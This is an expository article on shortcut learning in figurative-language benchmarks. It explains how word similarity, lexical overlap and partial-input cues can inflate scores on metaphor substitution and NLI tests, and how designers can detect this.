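# Shortcut learning in figurative-language benchmarks: can word similarity pass for understanding?

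## Figurative language, substitution tests and shortcuts

Figurative language has an intended meaning that differs from the literal meaning of its words. To test whether language models can interpret it, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Many of these questions are substitution tests, in which the tester replaces a figurative word or phrase with another expression and the model judges whether the meaning stays the same.

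*Metaphor Understanding Challenge Dataset for LLMs* (Tong, Choenni and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Mark's promotions and progress up the company ladder", with "hierarchy" and "steps" as candidate replacements for "ladder". A reader can choose between them by working out what the sentence means. Promotions move a person through the ranks of a firm, so the ladder must be those ranks, which "hierarchy" also describes. "Hierarchy" therefore gives an apt paraphrase, one that keeps the figurative meaning in context, while "steps" gives an inapt one because it keeps only the idea of something to climb.

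A model can also answer without the sentence, by comparing "ladder" with each candidate and choosing the closer word. How well the question detects this shortcut depends heavily on the wrong answer it offers. People climb both ladders and steps, so comparing literal meanings leads the model to choose "steps", which is wrong. If the choice were between "hierarchy" and "violin", the same method would produce the right answer, and the score would not show that the model had ignored Mark and his promotions.

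### Metaphor, simile and idiom

Much of the research on metaphor in language models starts from conceptual metaphor theory, which Lakoff and Johnson set out in 1980. As *Dissecting Incongruity* (Tong, 2026) explains the theory, a metaphor in language is rooted in a mapping between two areas of thought, the source domain that the metaphor borrows from and the target domain that it describes. "He attacked every point in her argument" borrows from war to describe a dispute. In Mark's sentence, the source domain is climbing and the target domain is a career. The mapping carries over relations as well as single words: a higher rung corresponds to a higher rank, and a fall would correspond to losing one's position.

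Metaphor in this sense is common. In the VU Amsterdam Metaphor Corpus, a collection of academic, news, fiction and conversational texts that linguists annotated by hand, about one word in eight is metaphorical.

A simile states a comparison explicitly, with a word such as "like" or "as". *Testing the Ability of Language Models to Interpret Figurative Language* (Liu, Cui et al., 2022) breaks such expressions into a subject, a relation and an object. In "Her commitment is as sturdy as plywood", these are her commitment, sturdiness and plywood. This simile names the relation, but a metaphor usually leaves the reader to infer it. "Her commitment is plywood", for example, might be about strength or about cheapness. Conceptual metaphor theory still treats similes as metaphors because the underlying mapping is of the same kind.

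An idiom is a fixed phrase with a figurative meaning of its own, such as "up in the air" for "undecided". Some writers call idioms dead metaphors, but Tong distinguishes the two, citing evidence that people process them differently. Idioms also need different tests, because no single word in "up in the air" means "undecided", so replacing one word at a time doesn't work.

Metaphors range from conventional to novel. A conventional metaphor is a figurative use common enough to be in a dictionary, such as "attacking" an argument. A novel metaphor is one the reader must work out. Tong's example is "Fear coiled around his heart." The dictionary Tong consulted gives "coil" only one sense, a movement of something long and thin, and fear has no shape. The psychologists Brian Bowdle and Dedre Gentner have proposed that people interpret a novel metaphor by comparing its two domains, and that as the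 metaphor becomes familiar they shift to categorization, which is less demanding.

Familiarity may help a language model too. Programs often represent a word as a word vector, a list of numbers learned from the words that appear near it. If enough people write about corporate ladders, the vector for "ladder" will move towards the one for "hierarchy". Tong and colleagues took their wrong answers from literal senses and expected them to be closer to the metaphorical words than the right answers were. On average the right answers were closer, possibly because so many of the metaphors were conventional. Word similarity can therefore favour the right answer or a wrong one, and a test designer has to check which it does on the items in the test.

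### Three ways to pose the question

Many benchmarks have the model choose a paraphrase. One item from Liu and colleagues begins "Her commitment is as sturdy as", ends in either "plywood" or "oak", and offers the readings "committed" and "uncommitted". The tester can prompt the model to name its choice or, as Liu and colleagues did with several models, compare the probabilities it assigns to the sentence followed by each reading. The answers are easy to mark, but the two options cover only one line of interpretation, even when an expression allows several. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this for "He hustles like he's a billionaire's son", where their options concern only how hard he works. A reader might equally take it to mean that he uses his father's contacts.

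In some tests, the model labels one paraphrase at a time as apt or inapt. Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026), in *The Geometry of Metaphor*, used "The politician is transparent", which is an apt paraphrase of "The politician is glass" but not of "The politician is a wall". Eight open models from 2023 and 2024 labelled between 70% and 86% of such items correctly.

A second format is natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) makes another (the hypothesis) true, false or neither. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri, 2025) illustrates it with the verb "devour" used of reading. "She devoured the novel" entails that she read it eagerly, but not that she ate it. Several datasets merge "false" and "neither" into a single "not entailed" class, so a tester who compares scores across datasets should check how many answers the model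 had to choose from.

In free paraphrase, the model writes out the meaning itself. Li and colleagues give the model a sentence such as "The welcome was warm" and have it complete "The meaning of 'warm' is"; their sample answer is "affectionate and emotionally inviting". The model has no answer options to compare, but it can still succeed by recalling a common figurative sense of "warm". The tester also has to decide which answers to accept.

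Researchers still use both multiple-choice and free-paraphrase tests. In *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) ran both on three small Qwen3 models, using Tong and colleagues' dataset. Before any extra training, the models chose the right replacement word on 54% to 61% of items. Their recall on free paraphrases, a measure of how many of the expected answers they produced, was 0.35 to 0.47. The lower figures also reflect good paraphrases that were missing from the list of expected answers, so the gap does not show that the models understood more in one format than in the other.

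### Where the substitution test comes from

The substitution format goes back to *Automatic Metaphor Interpretation as a Paraphrasing Task* (Shutova, 2010). Most earlier systems relied on hand-coded knowledge about metaphor and returned their interpretations in formats other than text. Shutova wanted output that other language software could use directly, so she defined metaphor interpretation as paraphrasing, in which a system replaces the figurative word with a literal one that means the same in that context. For example, "stir excitement" becomes "provoke excitement".

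Her program began by collecting verbs that occur in the same context in a large body of British English, and it ranked them by likelihood. For a candidate *i*, with context words *w*₁ to *w*ₙ standing in grammatical relations *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, the score was

L(i) = P(i) × P(w₁, r₁ | i) × … × P(wₙ, rₙ | i)

With only one context word, as in "stir excitement", the ranking depended on how often each verb took "excitement" as its object. The program then used WordNet, a database that arranges word senses from general to specific, to discard candidates that shared no element of meaning with the figurative verb. "Create" ranked first after this step. Finally, the program re-ranked the verbs by how strongly each was associated with objects of the relevant kind. "Create" takes many kinds of objects, so "provoke" moved above it.

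Seven volunteers judged the program's top-ranked paraphrases for 62 test phrases, and by their judgements 81% were correct. That is striking for a program whose only information about feelings or careers came from counts of which verbs go with which nouns and a database of related words. The WordNet step compared two words outside their sentence. Shutova had a good reason to include it, because similarity between concepts is a large part of what makes a metaphor work. Killing a computer process and terminating it, for example, share the idea of an ending. Word similarity is a tempting cue because it is often evidence for the right answer. For "mend marriage", however, the last step rejected the correct "improve" in favour of "repair", which is close to "mend" and just as figurative.

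Shutova also had five people write their own paraphrases, but free answers made marking difficult, as they still do. Most of the five offered only "create" for "stir" in "stir excitement", so the program got less credit for ranking "provoke" first, although Shutova considered "provoke" more precise.

Later research on interpretation mainly followed her definition, according to Tong. One drawback of the definition, which Tong's discussion brings out, is that a correct substitute can still lose part of what the metaphor conveyed, since "attack an argument" carries shades of meaning that "criticise an argument" lacks. The 2010 evaluation also contained no prepared wrong answers, so it could show that a program produced good substitutes but not whether it would have rejected a tempting bad one.

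### Shortcuts

The best-known description of the general problem is in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. For example, an image classifier may recognise cows by the grass they stand on, and then miss a cow on a beach. Similarly, a student who has memorised a chapter can outscore one who understood it if the exam tests facts such as how many elephants Hannibal had. In a benchmark, a shortcut is therefore a rule that gives right answers without the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

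A small experiment by Geirhos and colleagues shows why ordinary testing misses shortcuts. They trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could therefore tell them apart by at least three features: shape, number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or position. Testing on new pictures made the same way cannot show which one the network uses, because all three still work. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, the network fell to random guessing because it had learned to rely on position.

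The same reasoning applies to sentences. If the wrong answers in a metaphor benchmark tend to have nothing to do with the figurative word, holding back a thousand items for the final test doesn't fix the problem, because those items have the same flaw. The test needs shortcut-breaking items, on which the suspected rule gives the wrong answer. The ladder question is one such item for any model that chooses answers by literal similarity.

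Geirhos and colleagues were writing mainly about networks trained on one part of a dataset and tested on another. Current language models are often given a benchmark only through a prompt, so they may have learned their word associations earlier, from general text. Their definition of a shortcut still applies, because it depends on whether a rule can produce correct answers without the intended ability, not on where the model learned the rule.

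### Lexical overlap and lexical similarity

Two easily confused kinds of word matching can serve as shortcuts. Lexical overlap is the extent to which two sentences share words. Lexical similarity is how close two words are in meaning or usage when considered outside any sentence.

Word overlap and word similarity are different measures. "The lawyer won the case" and "An attorney prevailed in court" have no words in common, but "lawyer" is similar to "attorney" and "won" to "prevailed". "The welcome was warm" and "The welcome was brief" share three of their four words, but "warm" and "brief" have little to do with each other.

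Overlap is a matter of counting. For similarity, programs commonly take the cosine of the angle between two word vectors *u* and *v*:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A value near 1 means that the two words appear in similar contexts, not necessarily that they mean the same thing. "Hot" and "cold" can have close vectors because they occur in the same sorts of sentence. High overlap is no more reliable as a guide to meaning. One question in *Probing Semantic Alignment, Lexical Invariance, and Syntactic Influence in LLM Metaphor Processing* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has among its options "The blanket does not keep me warm" and "The blanket keeps me very warm", which have opposite meanings.

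The format determines which of these cues a model can exploit. In the ladder question, both candidate sentences repeat everything except one word, so overlap doesn't help and only similarity can favour one of them. Overlap is often more useful in NLI items. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri point out that many figurative NLI datasets are built by replacing words, so a true hypothesis repeats most of its premise. A designer has to make sure that the false hypotheses repeat just as much.

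### What counts as interpreting

Geirhos and colleagues remark that which rule counts as the intended one depends on the observer. A test of interpretation therefore needs a stated criterion. A workable criterion is that the answer changes when the contextual meaning changes and stays the same when only the wording changes.

In "Mark painted the ceiling from the company ladder", the ladder is a physical object, so a model that interprets the sentence should change its substitute from "hierarchy" to "steps". In "Mark kept being promoted and rose up the company ladder", the wording is new but the meaning is unchanged, so the answer should remain "hierarchy". The plywood and oak sentences apply the first half of the criterion. They form a minimal pair, two test items that differ in one word or phrase and have different right answers. A model that picks "committed" regardless of the wood gets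 one of the two right. Over many such pairs, it would score 50% on single items and zero on pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which both answers are correct.

Ye and colleagues ran a similar experiment. They had seven models list twenty substitutes for a word, once with its sentence and once without. A pair of lists scored 1 if they had any word in common, and otherwise the highest cosine similarity between a word in one list and a word in the other. On a scale of 100, the models averaged between 65 and 82. A single match is easy to get with twenty words in each list, and Ye and colleagues warn that agreement does not prove that a model ignores context. A model might offer "hierarchy" for "ladder" on its own because the career sense is so common, and offer it again for Mark's sentence because it is correct there. Stable answers are therefore weak evidence that a model ignores context unless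 the sentence calls for a different substitute than the word alone.

The criterion concerns only a model's answers and does not settle whether word knowledge counts as understanding. To meet it, a model must keep its answer when a rewording preserves the meaning and change it when the meaning changes. A model that always picks "hierarchy" will pass every rewording of the sentence about Mark's promotions but fail when the sentence is changed so that Mark needs to paint a ceiling. A model that changes its answer after any edit will catch many real changes of meaning, but it will also change its answer when someone merely rephrases the question.

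## How matching words can earn a high score

The word-matching shortcut can be written as a rule that chooses the candidate whose vector is closest to the replaced word's vector. Closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries divided by the product of their lengths.

The simplest word vectors are counts of neighbouring words. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives counts from Wikipedia of how often "computer", "data", "result", "pie" and "sugar" occur near certain words. The counts are 2, 8, 9, 442 and 25 for "cherry"; 0, 0, 1, 60 and 19 for "strawberry"; and 1670, 1683, 85, 5 and 4 for "digital". The cosine of these counts is 0.97 between "cherry" and "strawberry" and 0.02 between "cherry" and "digital". "Cherry" occurs near "pie" seven times as often as "strawberry" does,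 but this hardly affects the cosine, which compares the proportions in the two lists and not their totals. Real vectors have far more entries, and most current methods learn them instead of counting, but the principle is the same.

Let *r* be the rule's score by itself, which is the share of items on which the right answer is closer to the replaced word than any wrong answer is. Suppose, with invented values, that the cosine with "ladder" is 0.4 for the right answer, "hierarchy", 0.6 for "steps" and 0.1 for "violin". The rule then chooses correctly when the wrong answer is "violin" but not when it is "steps". If a hundred-item test has eighty wrong answers like "violin" and twenty like "steps", r = 0.8.

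In a real dataset, r depends on how the designers wrote the wrong answers. Owers, Shutova and Lewis (2024), in *Density Matrices for Metaphor Understanding*, took 171 sentences with metaphorical verbs and wrote an inapt paraphrase of each, usually using a synonym of the verb's most common sense. For "He showered her with presents", the apt paraphrase is "He gave her presents" and the inapt one is "He sprinkled her with presents". They compared the verbs alone, using density matrices, which store several senses of a word together. For five of their eight density-matrix models, the similarity scores correlated negatively with the ratings of ten human judges (−0.18 to −0.25). In the one model they examined item by item, the inapt verb was usually closer to the metaphorical verb, so r was below one half. Tong and colleagues' dataset has similar wrong answers but showed the opposite tendency,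 so designers have to compute r rather than infer it from how they wrote the wrong answers.

Even a computed r is an estimate, because the tester normally uses publicly available vectors, and the similarities inside the model being tested may differ from the ones those vectors give.

### What the score is made of

A model may interpret some items and match words on the others. Suppose that it interprets a share *u* of the items, always correctly, and follows the similarity rule on the rest. Then

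accuracy = u + (1 − u)r

With r = 0.8, a model that interprets nothing scores 0.80, and one that interprets half the items scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90. A large difference in ability produces a gap of ten percentage points. On shortcut-breaking items, r is 0 by definition, so the same two models score 0 and 0.50.

A low score on shortcut-breaking items can also come from guessing. The table compares four imaginary models on a two-option test with r = 0.8.

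| Model | All items | Items the rule gets right | Shortcut-breaking items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule throughout | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Interprets half, follows the rule on the rest | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Interprets half, guesses the rest | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Guesses throughout | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The second and fourth models both score 0.50 on the shortcut-breaking items, and their scores differ only on the other items. A tester therefore needs both kinds of item and should report the scores for each separately.

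Solving the formula for u gives u = (accuracy − r) / (1 − r). An estimate of u from a published score is very sensitive to r. For an accuracy of 0.90, u is 0.67 if r is 0.70, 0.50 if r is 0.80, and 0.17 if r is 0.88.

The formula also assumes that the model is equally likely to interpret an item whether or not the rule gets it right. That may well be false, because conventional metaphors are probably easier to interpret and the rule probably does better on them too. With u = 0.5 and r = 0.8, the model interprets half the items and the rule gets 80% right. If the rule gets all the interpreted items right anyway, the model scores 0.80 overall and 0 on the shortcut-breaking items, the same as a model that interprets nothing. If the interpreted half includes every shortcut-breaking item, the model scores 1.00 on both. Overall accuracy can therefore lie anywhere from 0.80 to 1.00, and the formula's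 value of 0.90 is correct only if whether the model interprets an item is unrelated to whether the rule gets it right.

### Measuring overlap and similarity

To find out whether a test rewards word matching, a designer first needs to measure how closely the words match. Four measures are common, two for lexical overlap and two for similarity. Chakrabarty, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) built the Figurative-NLI dataset in *Figurative Language in Recognizing Textual Entailment*. One pair from it will illustrate the two overlap measures: "The tax cut will fertilize the economy" and "The tax cut will help the economy".

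Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words two sentences share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The tax-cut sentences share five words ("the", "tax", "cut", "will" and "economy") out of seven, so they score 5/7, or 0.71. Replacing "help" with "hurt" reverses the meaning but leaves the score unchanged. Word order doesn't affect the score. Jaccard counts only exact matches, so "help" and "helps" count as different words unless the tester first reduces words to their stems.

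Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Turning "fertilize" into "help" takes seven edits, and so does turning it into "hurt". The measure picks up shared stems, but a single edit can reverse a sentence's meaning, as when "The plan will not work" becomes "The plan will now work". The distance also grows with sentence length, so a tester who compares datasets should divide it by length. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri preferred it to Jaccard because, they argued, Jaccard works more at the level of meaning. This reason is hard to accept, since Jaccard contains no information about meaning.

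Word vectors do contain such information, so a tester can use their cosine to score "fertilize" against "help" directly. Their best-known weakness is that they often place opposites close together. *Antonym-Synonym Classification Based on New Sub-space Embeddings* (2019) notes that in GloVe, a widely used set of vectors, the nearest neighbours of "small" include "large" and "big" as well as "tiny" and "little". A high cosine between "fertilize" and "hurt" would therefore not be surprising. However, the weakness may lie more in the cosine than in the vectors. *Intuitive Contrasting Map for Antonym Embeddings* (2020) reports that a further program can learn to separate synonyms from antonyms using the information in word vectors. A language model could do something similar in its many layers, so a rule that fails when the tester applies it by cosine may work better inside the model.

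A sentence vector represents a whole sentence as one list of numbers. It can take account of word order and context, but a small edit that reverses the sentence's meaning may barely change the vector. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) compared two instructions about participants with chest tightness, one to withhold a study drug from them and one to administer it. The cosine similarity of the two vectors was 0.96. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports the same cosine similarity for a long sentence about grant funding that "may be available" and a copy in which it "may very well be available". Negating one of the two sentences raised the figure to 0.98. For figurative sentences in the "showered" dataset, Owers and colleagues found almost no correlation between human ratings and the similarities from two sentence encoders, the programs that produce such vectors.

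### Label leaks and easier comparisons

Critics of a benchmark score often confuse two kinds of high word overlap. In the first, the amount of overlap predicts the label. If every true hypothesis in an NLI dataset changed one word of its premise and every false hypothesis were a fresh sentence, a program that answered "entailed" whenever Jaccard similarity exceeded 0.5 would get every item right. This is a true shortcut because the wording reveals the answer. In the second, overlap is equally high under both labels. The same program would then answer "entailed" every time and gain nothing from the overlap, although the items may still be easy because the reader has only one word to compare.

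Figurative-NLI belongs to the second kind. Expert annotators had rewritten 150 literal sentences by replacing the verb with a metaphorical one, so that "help the economy" became "fertilize the economy". Chakrabarty and colleagues used the metaphorical sentence as the premise and the literal one as the entailed hypothesis. For the non-entailed hypothesis, they replaced the literal verb with its antonym. They did this by hand because automatic replacement often produced ungrammatical sentences. The result was 307 entailed and 306 non-entailed pairs. Since both kinds of hypothesis repeat nearly the whole premise, a program that labels every high-overlap pair as entailed gets about 307 of the 613 pairs right, or 50%.

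That figure shows that word overlap alone cannot explain the high scores on this dataset. RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model, scored 88% when Chakrabarty and colleagues tested it after training on a large general NLI dataset. A much cruder model with the same training scored 55%. It averaged the word vectors of each sentence and passed the two averages to a simple classifier. When two sentences share several words, averaging hides the one difference that matters.

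Overlap does make the comparison simple. A model only has to judge whether "fertilize" goes with "help" or with "hurt", without matching up two differently built sentences or finding which part has changed. It may be able to do this just by noticing that "fertilize" and "help" are favourable and "hurt" is not. So lexical similarity, or just the pleasantness of the words, can still predict the label when overlap cannot. A hypothesis such as "The tax cut will beautify the economy" would test this, because "beautify" is favourable but does not follow from the premise. Antonyms do not provide such items. Chakrabarty and colleagues chose antonyms because neutral hypotheses, which the premise neither supports nor contradicts, are hard to write by changing a single word.

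In the irony data from the same paper, by contrast, a program can score high without reading the pairs. Each premise is an ironic message, and the hypothesis is what its writer meant, which is usually the opposite. All 4,762 pairs in one set and 1,867 of the 2,000 in the other are labeled "not entailed", so a program that always gives that answer scores 100% on the first and 93.4% on the second. RoBERTa-large scored 94.8% and 93.4%. Chakrabarty and colleagues also note that most of the hypotheses contain an antonym or a negation, which might have been enough for the model to answer correctly. These scores are higher than the 88% on metaphor but provide far less evidence of interpretation.

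Word overlap can also push a score down. Frias wrote pairs of sentences in which the second either agreed with the first or reversed it, and tested whether sentence vectors put the agreeing pairs closer together. People naturally reverse a sentence by changing a word or two and restate it by changing most of the words. In Frias's material, the average word overlap (Jaccard similarity) was about 0.72 for reversals and 0.06 for full restatements. With pairs of that kind, every reversal came out closer than every restatement in 13 of 18 comparisons. Frias then retested the same encoders, changing only the pairs so that overlap was balanced across the two labels. The probability that an agreeing pair outranked a reversed one now ranged from 0.44 to 0.82, depending on the encoder and the task, where 0.5 is chance. The exact values are uncertain because each cell of the design had only ten pairs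 and a single author wrote the material.

The distinction matters for the broadest evidence linking overlap to scores on figurative language. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri measured the average Levenshtein distance between premise and hypothesis in five datasets and compared it with the accuracy of their best-performing model, Qwen2.5-72B.

| Dataset | Average distance in characters | Average sentence length in tokens | Accuracy |
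|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative-NLI | 6.1 | 7.3 | 95.4% |
| IMPLI | 12.4 | 9.1 | 95.0% |
| FLUTE | 23.6 | 8.7 | 87.5% |
| Fig-QA | 27.3 | 7.0 | 85.2% |
| Meta4XNLI | 101.4 | 16.0 | 90.5% |

The two datasets with the most overlap have the highest scores, and Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri conclude that overlap may explain the strong results. Accuracy also fell when they reworded whole sentences. Meta4XNLI does not fit the pattern. It has by far the least overlap, even allowing for its longer sentences, yet the model did better on it than on FLUTE or Fig-QA. The datasets also differ in other ways. Fig-QA consists of Liu and colleagues' plywood-and-oak items, whose unfamiliar comparisons may be harder to interpret. A single average per dataset also mixes entailed and non-entailed pairs, so it cannot reveal a leak. For Figurative-NLI, the way the pairs were made suggests that easier comparison is the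 more likely explanation.

A designer can check whether word overlap gives away the answer by computing average overlap and model accuracy separately for each label. If average overlap is equal across labels, the dataset doesn't reward the shortcut. A model may still have learned it elsewhere, in which case it will do well on entailed pairs and badly on the others. Some of RoBERTa-large's errors on Figurative-NLI fit this pattern. For example, when the premise said that an avalanche pulverised anything in its way, the model classified as entailed the hypothesis that it "protected" anything in its way. The model also rejected some true hypotheses with unusual metaphors, so the published examples don't show how much overlap contributed to its errors.

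### Why trained models match words

Training favors word-level cues because they are often right. A cue that helps predict text will leave traces in the model's vectors even if it is unreliable on a particular test.

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, looked for those traces at every layer, meaning each successive step in which a model turns its input into new vectors. They used triplets of an anchor sentence, a paraphrase, and a distractor with similar words but a different meaning. One anchor is "A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake." Its paraphrase is "The child looks at a cupcake while holding a spoon", and its distractor is "A child looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake." The distractor has the same words as the anchor, so their Jaccard similarity is 1, while the paraphrase scores 0.55. A layer passes if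 the anchor and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. If the three distances fell in random order, it would pass a third of the time.

The models were Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, each before and after training to follow instructions, and two models built to produce sentence vectors. Failures occurred at all depths, though less often in the later layers. The two sentence-vector models were almost perfect on triplets whose distractor named a different person or thing, such as "Andrew Durante is originally from" against "Justin Fleming was originally from". They did much worse when the distractor changed only an attribute or a relation, as when a motorcycle parked inside a building became one parked outside it. Figurative minimal pairs look more like triplets of this second kind, because they often differ by a single verb or adjective.

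Rizwan and colleagues found that failures caused by word overlap were most frequent around the middle layers of the models, even though a simple classifier had the most trouble recovering the input words there. These layers also performed poorly on many standard tests of meaning. They had lost some of the exact wording before they had organised the meaning well. Because the influence of wording does not fade steadily from layer to layer, testers have reason not to compute r from the vectors of one arbitrarily chosen layer.

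Rizwan and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict the next word and surface cues help it do so efficiently. Their evidence is that the curves for the original and instruction-trained models nearly coincide through the first half of the layers and separate only later. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, since they did not vary the first stage of training and describe their measurements as diagnostic, not causal. *CxMP* (2026), a benchmark of minimal pairs that includes sentences with their participants switched, provides some evidence on timing. Models answered at random early in training, then followed shallow rules, and finally became more accurate. The bias was smaller in larger models.

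However, a model may place the vectors of two sentences close together and still report correctly that one sentence does not follow from the other. Qwen2.5-72B must have done this, or something like it, for many of the Figurative-NLI pairs, in which the false hypothesis is almost a copy of the premise. High-scoring models did rely on word overlap to answer the HANS test of NLI, but that test dates from 2019. The 2026 layer measurements show that a source of the shortcut is still present in the open models tested, but not how often it determines their answers.

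An option's wording can also affect its score regardless of how closely it matches the question. When a tester scores options by the probability a model assigns them, a familiar phrase has an advantage over an unfamiliar one with the same meaning. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) replaced only the right answers in a set of science questions with the paraphrase that the model found most probable. The accuracy of a model with one billion parameters rose by about 8 points. Some rise was to be expected because they chose the most favourable wording, but this one was large enough to be a concern. When they replaced only the wrong answers in the same way, the model's accuracy fell by about 12 points. Models with 70 and 120 billion parameters were also sensitive to phrasing. In a metaphor test, a common literal phrase could therefore outscore a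 rare but apt one even if the model had not used the figurative word. Janeiro and colleagues suggest scoring every option by the best of several paraphrases.

A test that asks models to write their own paraphrases instead of choosing from options can still reward word matching, depending on how the answers are marked. One common automatic marker is BERTScore, which compares the vectors of the words in two texts. Rizwan and colleagues used it to score summaries of news articles and distractors that reused the articles' wording without summarising them. On 64% of the articles, the distractor scored at least as high as the summary. A metaphor test that used BERTScore to compare answers with the original figurative sentence could therefore reward a model for repeating that sentence's words.

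## Hiding part of the question to see whether the answer still shows

Computing overlap or similarity can only reveal a shortcut that the tester already suspects. Hiding part of the question takes less work and doesn't require the tester to suspect a particular shortcut. The tester hides a part that a real answer needs, runs the test again, and compares the new score, called a partial-input baseline, with chance and with the score on complete questions. If the baseline is well above chance, the remaining text gives away some of the answers, even if nobody yet knows how.

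What to hide depends on the shortcut. Suppose the tester removes the sentence about Mark's promotions and shows the model only "ladder", "hierarchy" and "steps". The model has to go by the words alone, so its score estimates r, the share of items that word similarity gets right, using the model's own associations rather than publicly available vectors. If the tester removes "ladder" as well, any success must come from the options, perhaps because right answers tend to be more common words. The tester can also keep the sentence and blank out only the figurative word, which leaves "Mark's promotions and progress up the company" followed by a gap. "Hierarchy" fits that gap well, so a model could choose it without learning that the sentence contained a metaphor, and a test with many such items measures gap-filling.

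### Trained classifiers and prompted models

With a classifier that learns from labelled examples, the tester removes the same part from every training and test item, trains a new classifier on what is left, and scores it on the test items. A new classifier is needed because one trained on complete questions might fail on truncated ones just because they look strange. For benchmarks without training items, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on a random half of the test items and scored it on the other half (*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*).

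A prompted model needs no training. The tester deletes the same part from the prompt and any worked examples, then asks for an answer. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, tells the model to answer "just by using the choices". Some replies will not name a valid option. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave each such reply 0.25 on four-option questions, the average score for guessing, because they attributed most of these failures to the unusual prompt. They also published the scores with those replies marked wrong, and their conclusions held either way.

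A model that favors one answer position can score above chance without using what the options say. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, gave models the four options from items in a Ukrainian examination for judges, without the questions. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.292, where chance is 0.25, but it answered A on 92% of the items, and A was the most common right answer. Putting the right answer in each position in turn and averaging the four accuracies corrects for this. If a model ignores what the options say, its accuracy when the right answer is at A equals the rate at which it picks A, and the same holds for the other letters. Those rates add up to 1, so the average is 0.25 no matter how strongly the model favors one position. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 12% of the time when the answer came first and 65% of the time when it came last, but its average across the four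 positions was 0.357, so it was also using the wording of the options.

When some labels are more common than others, the score to beat is what a model would get by always giving the most common label. Luck can also produce an impressive score on a small test. A model that guesses on 100 two-option items will score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. With 1,000 items, the range narrows to between 47% and 53%.

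### Hypotheses without premises

In 2018, two groups concurrently tried to predict NLI labels from the hypothesis alone. They mainly used SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 pairs. Crowd workers created it by reading a photo caption and writing one sentence that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) gave these sentences, without the captions, to a simple classifier that uses only words and pairs of adjacent words. It labelled 67.0% of the test items correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most frequent label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a successor that draws on more kinds of text, the classifier scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most frequent label.

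The cues came from the workers' habits. For a true sentence, they generalised, so a dog became an "animal" and a beach became "outdoors". For a sentence that might be true, they added a detail or a reason, which made "tall", "sad" and "because" signs of a neutral label. For a false sentence, they used "nobody", "no" or "never", or said that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. "Cat" was also a sign of a false sentence, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. Length was another cue, since about half of the hypotheses with twelve or more words were neutral. The instructions may have caused some of this, because their one worked example used both "animals" and "outdoors". A designer who hires people to write paraphrases should therefore vary the examples in the guidelines.

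Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural classifier on the hypotheses from ten datasets and beat the most frequent label on six of them. On SNLI it scored 69.0%. To find the words responsible, they computed for each word *w* and label *l*

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

In the SNLI sentences counted, "Nobody" appeared 52 times, always in a contradiction, so its score for that label was 1. "Asleep" appeared 43 times and scored 0.91. A designer needs the counts as well as the scores, since a perfect cue that appears five times hardly affects the total.

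One of the ten datasets, FN+, closely resembles a substitution test. Each hypothesis is the premise with one word replaced, and the label shows whether the meaning is preserved. For example, "That is the way the system works" entails "That is the way the framework works" but not "That is the way the system creations". The hypothesis-only classifier scored 61.1%, against 57.5% for always choosing the most frequent label, although the data contained few giveaway words. The classifier seems to have relied on grammar. Of the hypotheses it labelled correctly, Poliak and colleagues checked 50 that were entailed and 50 that were not. They found that 88% of the entailed hypotheses were grammatical, compared with only 20% of the others. A classifier can use the same cue in a metaphor test if the wrong substitutes don't fit the sentence grammatically.

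Some partial-input success comes from knowledge of the world. In another dataset, many hypotheses state whether someone or something in an event was sentient, aware or physically present. The classifier correctly judged that experts were sentient and a campaign was not. It scored 86.6% on this dataset, above the best published result for models that saw both sentences (80.6%). Poliak and colleagues do not count such knowledge as a flaw like "nobody", but an item answerable without the premise still doesn't test inference from it.

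These scores measure how many answers can be predicted from the hypotheses alone, not how many a full-input model gets that way. Gururangan and colleagues divided the test items into "easy" ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and "hard" ones, which it had not. The best of three full-input models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The easy items therefore raised its overall score of 86.5% considerably. But its score on the hard items was still more than twice chance, even though the cues they had found pointed to the wrong label, so the model must have been using the premises of many of these items. We also cannot attribute the whole 21-point drop to shortcuts, because items without obvious cues may be harder for other reasons.

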